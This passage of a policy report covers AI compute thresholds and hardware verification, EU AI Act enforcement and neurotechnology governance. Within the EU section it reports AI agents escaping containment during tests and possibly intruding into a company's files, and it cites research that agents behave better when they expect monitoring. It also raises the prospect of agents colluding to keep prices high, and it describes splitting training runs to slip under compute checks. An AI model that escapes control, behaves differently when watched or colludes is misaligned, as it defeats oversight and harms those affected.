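Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop a full system, which would then need another four years to spread widely enough. If they started in January 2027, the system would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

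Whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's computers. Some designers would require approval from a majority of governments, or from all of them. Requiring unanimity would protect a country against an unfair shutdown but would also let any one government block a justified one, and no detailed design resolves this trade-off.

### Why a fixed threshold erodes

Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold, because developers can get the same ability from less computing. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap allows as much capability as this amount of compute would have given at the start:

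*cap × g^t*

*g* is uncertain. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That puts *g* at about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so *g* could be higher or lower for a particular dangerous ability. The last row of the table is a pessimistic case, with *g* just above that range.

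| *g* | What a fixed cap is worth after 3 years | After 5 years | Time until it is worth 100 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 6 times as much | 19 times | 7.8 years |
| 3 | 27 times as much | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 216 times as much | 7,776 times | 2.6 years |

A treaty body could keep lowering the cap, but each cut would bring in smaller developers and more sites to inspect. Others want higher thresholds. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and notes that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. A threshold has to rise with the leading companies' spending if it is meant to cover only them, but it has to fall if it is meant to stop a particular dangerous ability.

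Some gains in ability don't show up in the training total. A developer can use a large model to teach a small one, whose own training stays below the threshold. Further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of its original training. Longer reasoning at inference isn't counted in the total either. If inspectors had to limit that as well, distinguishing training from inference would not be enough. They would also have to find out what the inference was for by examining how customers use the model.

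### Training across many sites, and published models

Most of these checks are designed for training that takes place in a few large buildings. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the most advanced models, but it weakens any rule that relies on large sites or very fast links between chips.

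Renting from many providers causes a similar problem. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that BLOOM's training, at 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been split into 58 jobs of 10^22. Each provider would see only one of these smaller jobs. Providers could detect the pattern by pooling their records, but many compete, and some would be in countries outside the agreement.

Chip inspectors cannot monitor how people use a model once its weights are published, because people can adapt copies on hardware too small to appear on any register. Ansari also cites research finding that models well below current thresholds can be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would disrupt much ordinary research and business.

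### A few years of engineering, or always behind?

Experts disagree widely about whether rival states could verify each other's AI work through hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging from production at scale in two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility.

Optimists can point out that sensors and traffic recorders can be installed in existing data centres, so a treaty wouldn't have to wait for new chips. Inspectors also don't need to catch every second of forbidden work, because a frontier training run lasts weeks or months and gives them many chances to detect it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defender has the advantage, especially when training uses many chips at once. They detected at least 99.6 per cent of such training. Rahman works at MIRI, which wants a treaty that depends on such methods, but he and Tajdari have published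 their code and invited others to defeat it.

Sceptics can reply that the researchers also invented most of the disguises they caught, and that a government would put far more effort into its own. Training methods also change for ordinary commercial reasons. A meter that detects training by a rhythm of about once a second would be less useful if developers stopped training in synchronised steps. Built-in limits are even slower. With *g* at 3, a cap set when chip companies began work would allow about 420 times as much by the earliest date in Ansari's estimate, five and a half years later. By then China may also make enough advanced chips of its own to ignore any rule that depends on a few foreign suppliers.

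The tests support the optimists on one task, spotting a large training run at a site inspectors already know about. They give much less support for measuring total compute, finding small scattered sites or judging inference. Even for the easiest task, the published evidence comes from single chips, small groups of chips and simulations. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment.

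## The European Union as a regulator of models deployed across borders

The European Union regulates AI models through its AI Act, which imposes duties on those who supply models in its 27 member countries, rather than by inspecting chips. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties for general-purpose models. No other supranational body has comparable power over AI developers. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of its enforcement powers, requesting information from companies.

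### Which companies the Act covers

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Gardhouse and colleagues add that it covers AI systems abroad whose output people use in the EU. The Act therefore covers a company in Seoul that sells its model online to customers in Milan, even if the company has no European office. Such a company normally has to appoint a representative in the EU to keep its documents and deal with the authorities.

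According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. An open licence excuses a provider from some of the paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk.

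Systemic risk is a danger from the abilities of the most advanced models that could spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach that total in about a month. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model should not be classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, so an outdated threshold does less harm here than it would in a treaty with a fixed cap. But the system relies on providers to add up their own compute and report it honestly.

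A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, signing gives a provider a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused in 2025 but must still comply with the Act by other means.

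### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose a Canadian company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it across the EU without letting outsiders test it. A French firm that builds software on the model finds that it will help plan cyberattacks, and complains to the Commission's AI Office. The office has set up channels for such complaints and for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

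The office would probably begin with a request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model through the company's ordinary interface or by examining the model's source code. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

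The Commission can then tell the company to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows a demand for risk reduction only if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. These demands are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Withdrawal would be simple if the Canadian company ran the model on its own servers, but not if it had published the weights.

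The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so a company with 40 billion in turnover could pay up to 1.2 billion. A start-up with 50 million could pay up to 15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

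The company could challenge the decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Judicial review protects companies, but it is slow. The Commission fined Google over its shopping service in 2017, and the final judgment came in 2024. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times in those seven years.

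Emergency orders would partly make up for the delay. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules that would let the Commission keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence when there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

### What the Commission has actually used

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. Chinese companies were among them.

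The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific requests about the agents that had escaped from tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient, according to a report relayed in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked each company to list every case in which a model had broken containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what the company had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the Act's panel of independent scientists contributed questions.

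Virkkunen said in November that companies did report incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report works better than the voluntary disclosure Australia depended on, but companies can't report information they don't have.

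Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. No evaluation, corrective order, market restriction or fine under the rules for general-purpose models had become public.

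The Commission's unit for evaluating models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than four for each of the ten or so companies that received safety questions. Outside experts can help, but they need access to valuable secrets and must be independent of the companies they examine.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

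The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no power over the escaped agents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face.

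That reading would give the Commission jurisdiction, but the duty to assess risks would start only after an agent had escaped, when it is less useful. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the escapes were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be easier to argue if the agent ran on a model already on sale, because its provider would already have owed the EU a risk assessment.

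One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide judges, excludes models used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This protects the companies only partly, because an agent that broke into a European company's files could affect people's rights and so fall outside the exclusion. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and no case has reached them.

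### What national authorities still supervise

According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

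This division can put identical products under different regulators. If OpenAI sells a recruitment agent built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a Dutch start-up sells an identical agent built on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent. If a Polish employer uses the agent, the Polish authority may also become involved. Each regulator may see only its own part of a fault, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such splits could delay intervention.

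Still, the EU can settle disagreements in a way that separate countries cannot. If the Polish authority banned the agent for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, it would notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objected within three months, all of them would have to take similar measures. If one did object, the Commission would decide whether the ban was justified, and its decision would bind the rest. The fragmentation therefore consists mostly of delay, uneven staffing and scattered evidence.

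The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI in products such as medical devices.

| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
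| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will share enforcement, and that victims can also go directly to court.

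### How well the rules fit agents

Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but the strictest rules for systems apply only to those classed as high-risk. Classification often depends on what the provider intends the agent for, and a general-purpose agent has no single intended use. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider consistently ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the other documents showed that people could reasonably be expected to use the agent for high-risk purposes.

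Even an agent in the right category is difficult to assess. High-risk systems must be accurate, but accuracy is hard to judge when no decision is clearly correct. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities may conflict. They also cite research indicating that agents may behave better when they expect to be monitored. A provider must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification, but changes it planned for at the start don't count as substantial. An agent designed to keep learning in use could therefore change a great deal without a new assessment.

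The Omnibus improved the rules for products with several suppliers. If a customer turns a general assistant into a tool for screening job applicants, the customer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documents, describe known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not adapt the system for high-risk uses. Cautious lawyers will probably include that statement in every contract.

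Agents that deal with each other are even harder to regulate. Signatories of the Code of Practice must consider whether their models could collude with other AI systems, and must test models with the tools an agent would have. But a developer can't test its model against every agent it will meet. If one company's buying agent and another's selling agent settled into a pattern that kept prices high, each might still pass its own assessment, and each provider would have only half the record of their dealings.

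The EU's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the duties on model providers are the EU's main AI-specific safeguard for agents. Those duties can make a model less likely to attack a website, but they do much less to protect against an employer giving a well-tested model too many passwords.

### Where the Commission gets its authority

The Commission can fine a foreign AI company because member states gave the EU power over their single market long before it began regulating AI. The Omnibus, like the original Act, rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the single market works. The Commission proposed the Act, but it became law only after the directly elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, had approved it. Parliament can also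 dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

Courts make that authority binding on companies. Since a 1964 judgment, national judges have had to apply EU law even when it conflicts with their own country's law. The Commission has no bailiffs, so if a company refuses to pay a fine, national officials collect it under national procedure. The Court of Justice can also fine a government that defies EU law.

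The Act's powers over companies could not work in the same way without these institutions. Diplomats could copy the text into a world treaty fairly quickly, but the body enforcing it would still need courts whose orders governments obey and officials who would seize a company's assets on its behalf. The six founding states began building this system in the 1950s, starting with coal and steel.

The legal basis also limits what the Commission can do. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising because it went further than the single market required. A law based on the single market tends to focus on products that enter it, which helps explain why the AI Act barely covers experiments inside a laboratory in San Francisco.

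Foreign companies have no vote on EU law, just as European companies have none on American chip controls. But the EU gives foreign companies written rules, a hearing and access to a court that can overrule the regulator.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has used a traditional treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. Golpayegani and colleagues count 18 countries and the EU among the signatories, including Britain, Ukraine, Canada and Japan. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. No signatory had ratified it as of March 2026.

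Parties to the convention would have to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They would assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions and consider whether to ban some uses. Each party may either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or choose other measures that serve the same purpose, so two parties could treat the same developer very differently.

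The convention does not cover national defence, and parties may exclude activities that protect national security. It also exempts research, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This limit on the exemption would suit the case of an agent that escapes from a test better than the AI Act's exemption does, but the convention has no regulator to apply it.

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | Council of Europe convention |
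| --- | --- | --- |
| What may the body decide? | Whether a provider complies and its model may stay on the market | Recommendations on how to apply the convention |
| Who gave it that power? | EU treaties, Parliament and national governments | States that ratify |
| How would it know of a breach? | Company reports, complaints and evaluations | Reports by the states themselves |
| What can it do about one? | Fine the provider or restrict the model | Discuss the case with the state |
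| Who stays outside? | Companies that avoid the EU market; military users | Non-parties; defence bodies |

The convention's weak enforcement allows it to reach more countries. Canada and Japan would hardly accept fines from Brussels for their own governments' use of AI, but they could sign a text that left enforcement to them.

### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules outside the EU. Companies may follow the rules everywhere because a separate European version costs more, and foreign governments may copy them. The EU's data protection regulation is the usual example of both.

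For AI models, the effect should be strongest where a provider does the compliance work only once. If a company tests a model for biological risks or protects its weights from theft to satisfy the EU, customers in Brazil benefit too. The effect should be weak for anything a company can switch on and off by country, such as a feature it blocks in France but keeps running in the United States.

Foreign legislation offers some support for the claim. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative and imposes safety duties above a compute threshold. Korean legislators may have borrowed from the EU, but their threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and their largest administrative fine, 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), is far smaller than the EU's.

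Critics point to products that arrived late in Europe. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch. Meta's AI assistant arrived in March 2025, roughly a year and a half after its American launch. Apple held back its AI features for European iPhones until spring 2025. The first two delays mainly concerned data protection, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they can't have caused these delays. The delays show that companies will keep a product out of Europe while they argue about the rules, though all three products eventually launched there.

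Foreign governments can push back too. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions. In December 2025 the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. The Omnibus delay was not necessarily a concession to this pressure, since European companies had also asked for more time and the technical standards they needed were not ready.

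If the Commission used its strongest sanction and took a leading American model off the market, thousands of European businesses would have to rebuild their software on another model, perhaps within days. Fines are therefore a more credible threat, but they could still provoke retaliation from the United States, which supplies most of Europe's advanced models and controls the export of the chips they run on.

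## Brain-computer interfaces and computing with living neurons

Chip controls and market rules work best on large data centres and on companies that need a big market, and are much less effective for a coin-sized brain implant or a dish of living cells. Radu (2025), in *Cognitive frontiers*, found no binding international framework for neurotechnology (devices and methods that record or alter nervous system activity). National health regulators supervise the implants, and the international texts written for the field are only recommendations.

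### From electrode to device

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a machine. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the brain's motor areas still fire short electrical pulses, even if the signals no longer reach the muscles. Electrodes pick up the pulses, a chip amplifies and digitises them, and a program called a decoder translates the pattern into a cursor movement or a word.

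Developers train the decoder by recording brain activity while the person imagines known movements. A simple decoder gives each neuron a weight. Suppose it works out the cursor's speed to the right, in millimetres per second, from two neurons that fire *a* and *b* pulses a second:

*speed = 0.5 × (a − 20) − 0.3 × (b − 15)*

If the neurons fire 40 and 10 times a second, the speed is 11.5 and the cursor moves right. If the first electrode then slips and records nothing, the same intention gives a speed of −8.5 and the cursor moves left. Real decoders use many more signals, but they also need retraining when the signals change.

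Noland Arbaugh was the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) recounts that some of the implant's electrode threads pulled back within weeks of the operation, leaving fewer working electrodes. Neuralink changed how its software processed the signals and reported that his control improved. A patient may therefore depend on the maker's programmers long after surgery.

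Speech is harder to decode than cursor movement. One neural network matches brain activity to speech sounds, and a language model then predicts the most likely words. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body, could communicate this way with about 97 per cent of words correct. The language model improves accuracy, but it can also produce a plausible word the person did not intend.

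### Trials and approvals in late 2026

China approved NEO, an implanted BCI, for sale on 13 March 2026. ECNS's *China leads the world in invasive BCI products* (2026) calls it the first invasive BCI on any market, although its electrodes sit outside the brain, between the skull and the brain's tough outer membrane. NEO reads movement signals and uses them to close an air-powered glove around an object. To receive the implant, according to ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026), patients must be 18 to 60 years old and have a stable spinal cord injury in the neck that prevents them from grasping but leaves some use of the upper arm.

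The evidence comes from 36 operations, and all the patients improved to some degree, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, which relays the Chinese state agency Xinhua. That is too few to reveal uncommon harms. Even if none of the 36 had suffered a particular complication, its true rate could still be about 8 per cent:

*1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.08*

China is moving quickly on other devices too. A more invasive implant from the Shanghai company NeuroXess entered fast-track review in July (Qi, 2026, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). In September the Chinese regulator approved a standard for BCIs that use AI to process brain signals. The standard covers how companies collect, label, store and give access to the data, and takes effect in September 2027 (Du and Li, 2026, *China releases world’s first AI-enabled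 brain-computer interface medical device standard*).

In the United States, Neuralink announced on 25 November that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that normally precedes an application to sell a device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). More than 30 people in the United States, Canada and Britain had already received its brain implant in smaller studies. The clearance does not allow Neuralink to sell the implant (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Participants are expected to take part for about 24 months, and the FDA's later review could take another 12 to 18. If Neuralink waits for the full results before applying, it is unlikely to have approval before 2030.

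Paradromics (2026), a company in Texas, is at an earlier stage with a speech implant. It completed its first long-term implantation in June and says the participant now sends text messages and makes phone calls through a synthetic voice.

BCI trials take place in Europe, but devices reach the market more slowly there. *HYBRIDMINDS* (Buthut, Starke and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Berlin conference where manufacturers complained about the EU's medical-device regulation. The regulation does not treat BCIs as a single category, so each needs its own assessment. Martin Schüttler of CorTec, a German maker of brain implants, said that regulatory difficulties had forced the company to pursue feasibility studies in the United States. Manufacturers have an interest in lighter rules, but CorTec's move shows that differences between regulators affect where research happens.

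### How neurons in a dish compute

The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a computer, the CL1, that contains living human neurons. Technicians turn donated blood cells into stem cells and then into neurons, which they grow on a chip covered with electrodes. Software sends information to the cells as electrical pulses and reads the pulses they fire in return as output. The result determines the next stimulus, so the cells receive feedback on what they did.

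Researchers from the company demonstrated the method in 2022 with an earlier system that played a simple version of the game Pong. The position of the stimulus indicated where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse when the paddle hit the ball and random noise when it missed. Their rallies became longer with practice. One explanation is that neurons change their activity to make their surroundings more predictable, but scientists still dispute how to interpret the result.

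A rack of 20 CL1 units began running at the National University of Singapore in August 2026, according to Stan's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* reports plans for 120 units in Melbourne and up to 1,000 in Singapore, at about $35,000 each. It puts the number of neurons in each unit at 200,000, but IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 800,000, so the Singapore rack may hold anywhere from 4 million to 16 million. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* suggests that the larger figures come from coverage of the earlier system.

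The main argument for these machines is that they use little energy. Cortical Labs says a unit draws about 25 watts, and its chief executive has said that it uses less energy than a handheld calculator. The two statements cannot both be true of the whole machine, since a calculator needs a tiny fraction of a watt. The calculator comparison might describe only the cells, without their pumps and electronics. Low power is an advantage only if the machine does useful work, and IO+ notes that nobody has published benchmarks comparing it with ordinary servers. The cells also die after about six months.

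Customers can use the machines without a laboratory. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* lets them write code in a web browser and run it on neurons "from anywhere". FinalSpark, a Swiss company, also rents remote access to living neural tissue.

### What crosses borders

A student in Nairobi could now send stimuli to human cells in Melbourne. Her university's ethics committee may never hear of it, because she has no cells in her laboratory. An Australian committee may know in general what the company hosting the cells does, but not what she is running. Consent is also complicated, because a blood donor who agreed to medical research may not have expected paying customers to train the cells.

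Brain recordings cross borders even more easily. A consumer headset with five sensors, each taking 128 two-byte readings a second, produces about 4.6 megabytes an hour, roughly the size of a song. In a January 2026 guide, the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, cite how fast such data travel as a reason for global standards.

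Software updates travel in the other direction, from maker to patient. An update can restore a failing decoder, as it did for Arbaugh, but a faulty or malicious one could affect patients in several countries at once. Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, argues that a BCI could be medically safe and properly encrypted and still manipulate its user through the feedback it gives. Singapore has capable agencies for personal data, medical devices and computer networks, but Carter finds that none is responsible for protecting a user's thinking from interference. Carter relies on the agencies' legal mandates, not on recorded attacks, so the argument is evidence of a gap in responsibility more than of a present danger.

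Patients in most countries will also depend on foreign manufacturers, and their own country may be unable to repair an implant it has approved and paid for. Radu cites a UNESCO finding that six countries held 87 per cent of the neurotechnology patents filed in the largest patent offices between 2000 and 2020, with the United States alone holding 47 per cent.

### Emotiv: a Chilean court and an American company

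Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought a headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. The headset records electrical activity through the scalp. Because he used a free account, Girardi could not export his recordings, which Emotiv stored in its cloud. He sued, arguing that the company had not protected his brain data. Emotiv replied that users had consented to its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research.

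A Santiago appeal court rejected his claim, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed the decision and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The court held that research on the recordings needed specific consent, even after the company had anonymised them. It also told Chile's health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

Radu describes the ruling as a landmark for neurorights, proposed legal rights to protect the brain and mind. The court cited the new amendment, but it also relied on the older constitutional right to privacy and a 2006 law requiring consent for research on people. It might have reached the same result without the amendment.

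The ruling also shows how far a national court's power extends. Chile can stop imports of the headset, which gives a company that wants to sell there a reason to obey. But Chilean officials cannot inspect a server in the United States without help, so they must rely largely on the company's word that the data are gone. Deleting a recording also doesn't remove what an AI model may already have learned from it. The order covered only one man, though other Chileans owned the same headset.

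### Argus II: implants without a maker

The Argus II was a retinal implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light, and some could make out a doorway or the edge of a pavement. The American company Second Sight obtained European approval in 2011 and American approval in 2013. More than 350 people worldwide received the implant, which cost about $150,000.

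Second Sight stopped making the implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly ran out of money. *IEEE Spectrum* described the consequences for users in 2022. A Dutch user broke his external processor and had to look for a spare without the company's help. An American patient's doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan but could not get an answer from the company about the implant. Some users stopped using their implants, which surgeons could remove only with another operation.

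Regulators had checked the device before sale, and nothing in the story suggests that they missed a dangerous fault, but the maker's business failed. European approval did not require anyone in Europe to keep spare processors, and low sales gave competitors little reason to take over support. Second Sight later merged with another company, which continued work on a different brain implant, but the merger did not restore normal service to Argus users.

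Losing a device can also cause psychological injury. Buthut and colleagues report a talk by the philosopher Frederic Gilbert about a patient who experienced the forced removal of a brain implant as trauma. In one well-known case, an Australian woman with epilepsy had an implant that warned her of seizures. She wanted to keep it, but surgeons removed it after its American maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money.

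### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO began consulting on neurotechnology in 2021, and in 2023 its member states asked for a formal text. An expert group chaired by the French neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American law professor Nita Farahany drew on more than 8,000 contributions, according to UNESCO's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. Governments then revised the draft. Bulgaria (2024), for example, objected that wording about human flourishing "borders on a transhumanist perspective", meaning that it seemed to favour using technology to improve human beings. Delegates agreed on a final draft in May 2025, and the General Conference adopted it as the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 5 November. It took effect a week later.

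The Recommendation asks states to protect brain recordings, as well as data on eye movements, heart rate and sweating when anyone uses them to infer a person's mental state. By contrast, most mental-privacy laws cover only data taken directly from the nervous system, according to research Radu cites. Under such laws, a firm could face strict rules for a headset and far looser ones for a camera that infers the same emotion from the user's eyes.

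The provisions on work and childhood are among the most specific. Employers should consult workers before introducing neurotechnology, use it only with each worker's active consent, and let workers stop at any time. Healthy children should not use it merely to perform better. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that states should prohibit marketing to people while they sleep and using neural data in recommender systems to manipulate people.

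Like UNESCO's earlier text on AI, the Recommendation is non-binding (UN News, 2025). UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit each new recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report periodically on what they have done. But UNESCO cannot inspect a company or penalise a government that ignores the text. The United States, home to Neuralink, Paradromics and Emotiv, has given notice that it will leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026.

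Although this text is not binding, Inside Privacy suggests that courts and legislators may draw on it. It also says that UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act. However, the European Commission had proposed the Act seven months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, which could therefore have influenced only the later negotiations.

### The OECD and medical-device law

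The OECD had issued its own recommendation in 2019, and Radu counts 39 countries that have adhered to it. Its nine principles include safety assessment, protection of personal brain data, capable oversight bodies, and monitoring for misuse. They address how companies and researchers should develop the technology, while UNESCO's text deals more with how employers, schools and advertisers should use it. *Neuroethics guidance documents* (O'Shaughnessy, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 sets of guidance, including the OECD's, and found that documents aimed at a specific group usually gave the most concrete advice, while broader ones were less likely to lead directly to action but might do more to set the agenda.

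Medical-device law covers fewer products but has real force.

| | UNESCO Recommendation | OECD Recommendation | Medical-device law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What may the body decide? | Nothing binding on states or companies | Nothing binding on states or companies | Whether a trial may begin and a device may go on sale |
| Who gave it that power? | UNESCO's member states | OECD members and others that adhere | National legislatures or the EU |
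| How would it know of a breach? | Reports from governments | Reports from governments | Trial data, inspections and injury reports |
| What can it do about one? | Advise and publish | Advise and publish | Stop a trial, order a recall or withdraw approval |
| Who stays outside? | Non-members, soon including the United States | Most countries outside the OECD | Most headsets sold for leisure |

Device regulators already cooperate without a world authority. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the United States, the EU and China, publishes common technical guidance that each regulator can adopt. The EU goes further with a device regulation that binds all 27 member states.

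The main regulatory gap is in non-medical products. A company that sells a headset for meditation and makes no medical claim can usually avoid the rules for medical devices. EU device law covers non-medical equipment if it stimulates the brain through the skull, but not if it only records brain activity. Radu notes that there is also no agreed line between treatment and enhancement, so regulators may place the same product in different risk classes.

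### New rights or better use of old ones?

Supporters of neurorights want the law to protect mental privacy, personal identity, free choice, fair access to enhancement, and freedom from biased algorithms. Their best argument is that earlier lawmakers did not anticipate machines that could infer a thought or mood that a person has not chosen to reveal. Naming a right makes clear to judges and companies that this information needs special care. Chile added such protection to its constitution, and Colorado extended its privacy law in 2024 to cover neural data.

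Others argue that existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and equality already cover these interests, and that governments should explain how they apply. Radu reports that the Council of Europe and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee both took this position. New rights would also require a workable definition of "neural data". Companies could avoid the rules by using other sensors if the term covered only electrical recordings, but a definition that covered anything revealing a mental state may include an ordinary conversation.

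The Emotiv case gives the critics somewhat more support, because the decision relied heavily on older laws. The Argus case fits neither side's argument well. Its users needed spare parts, technical records and a staffed support line. A right to mental privacy does not provide these, and a general right to health does so only if a law specifies who must pay when the manufacturer fails.

### Should an international body oversee neural organoids?

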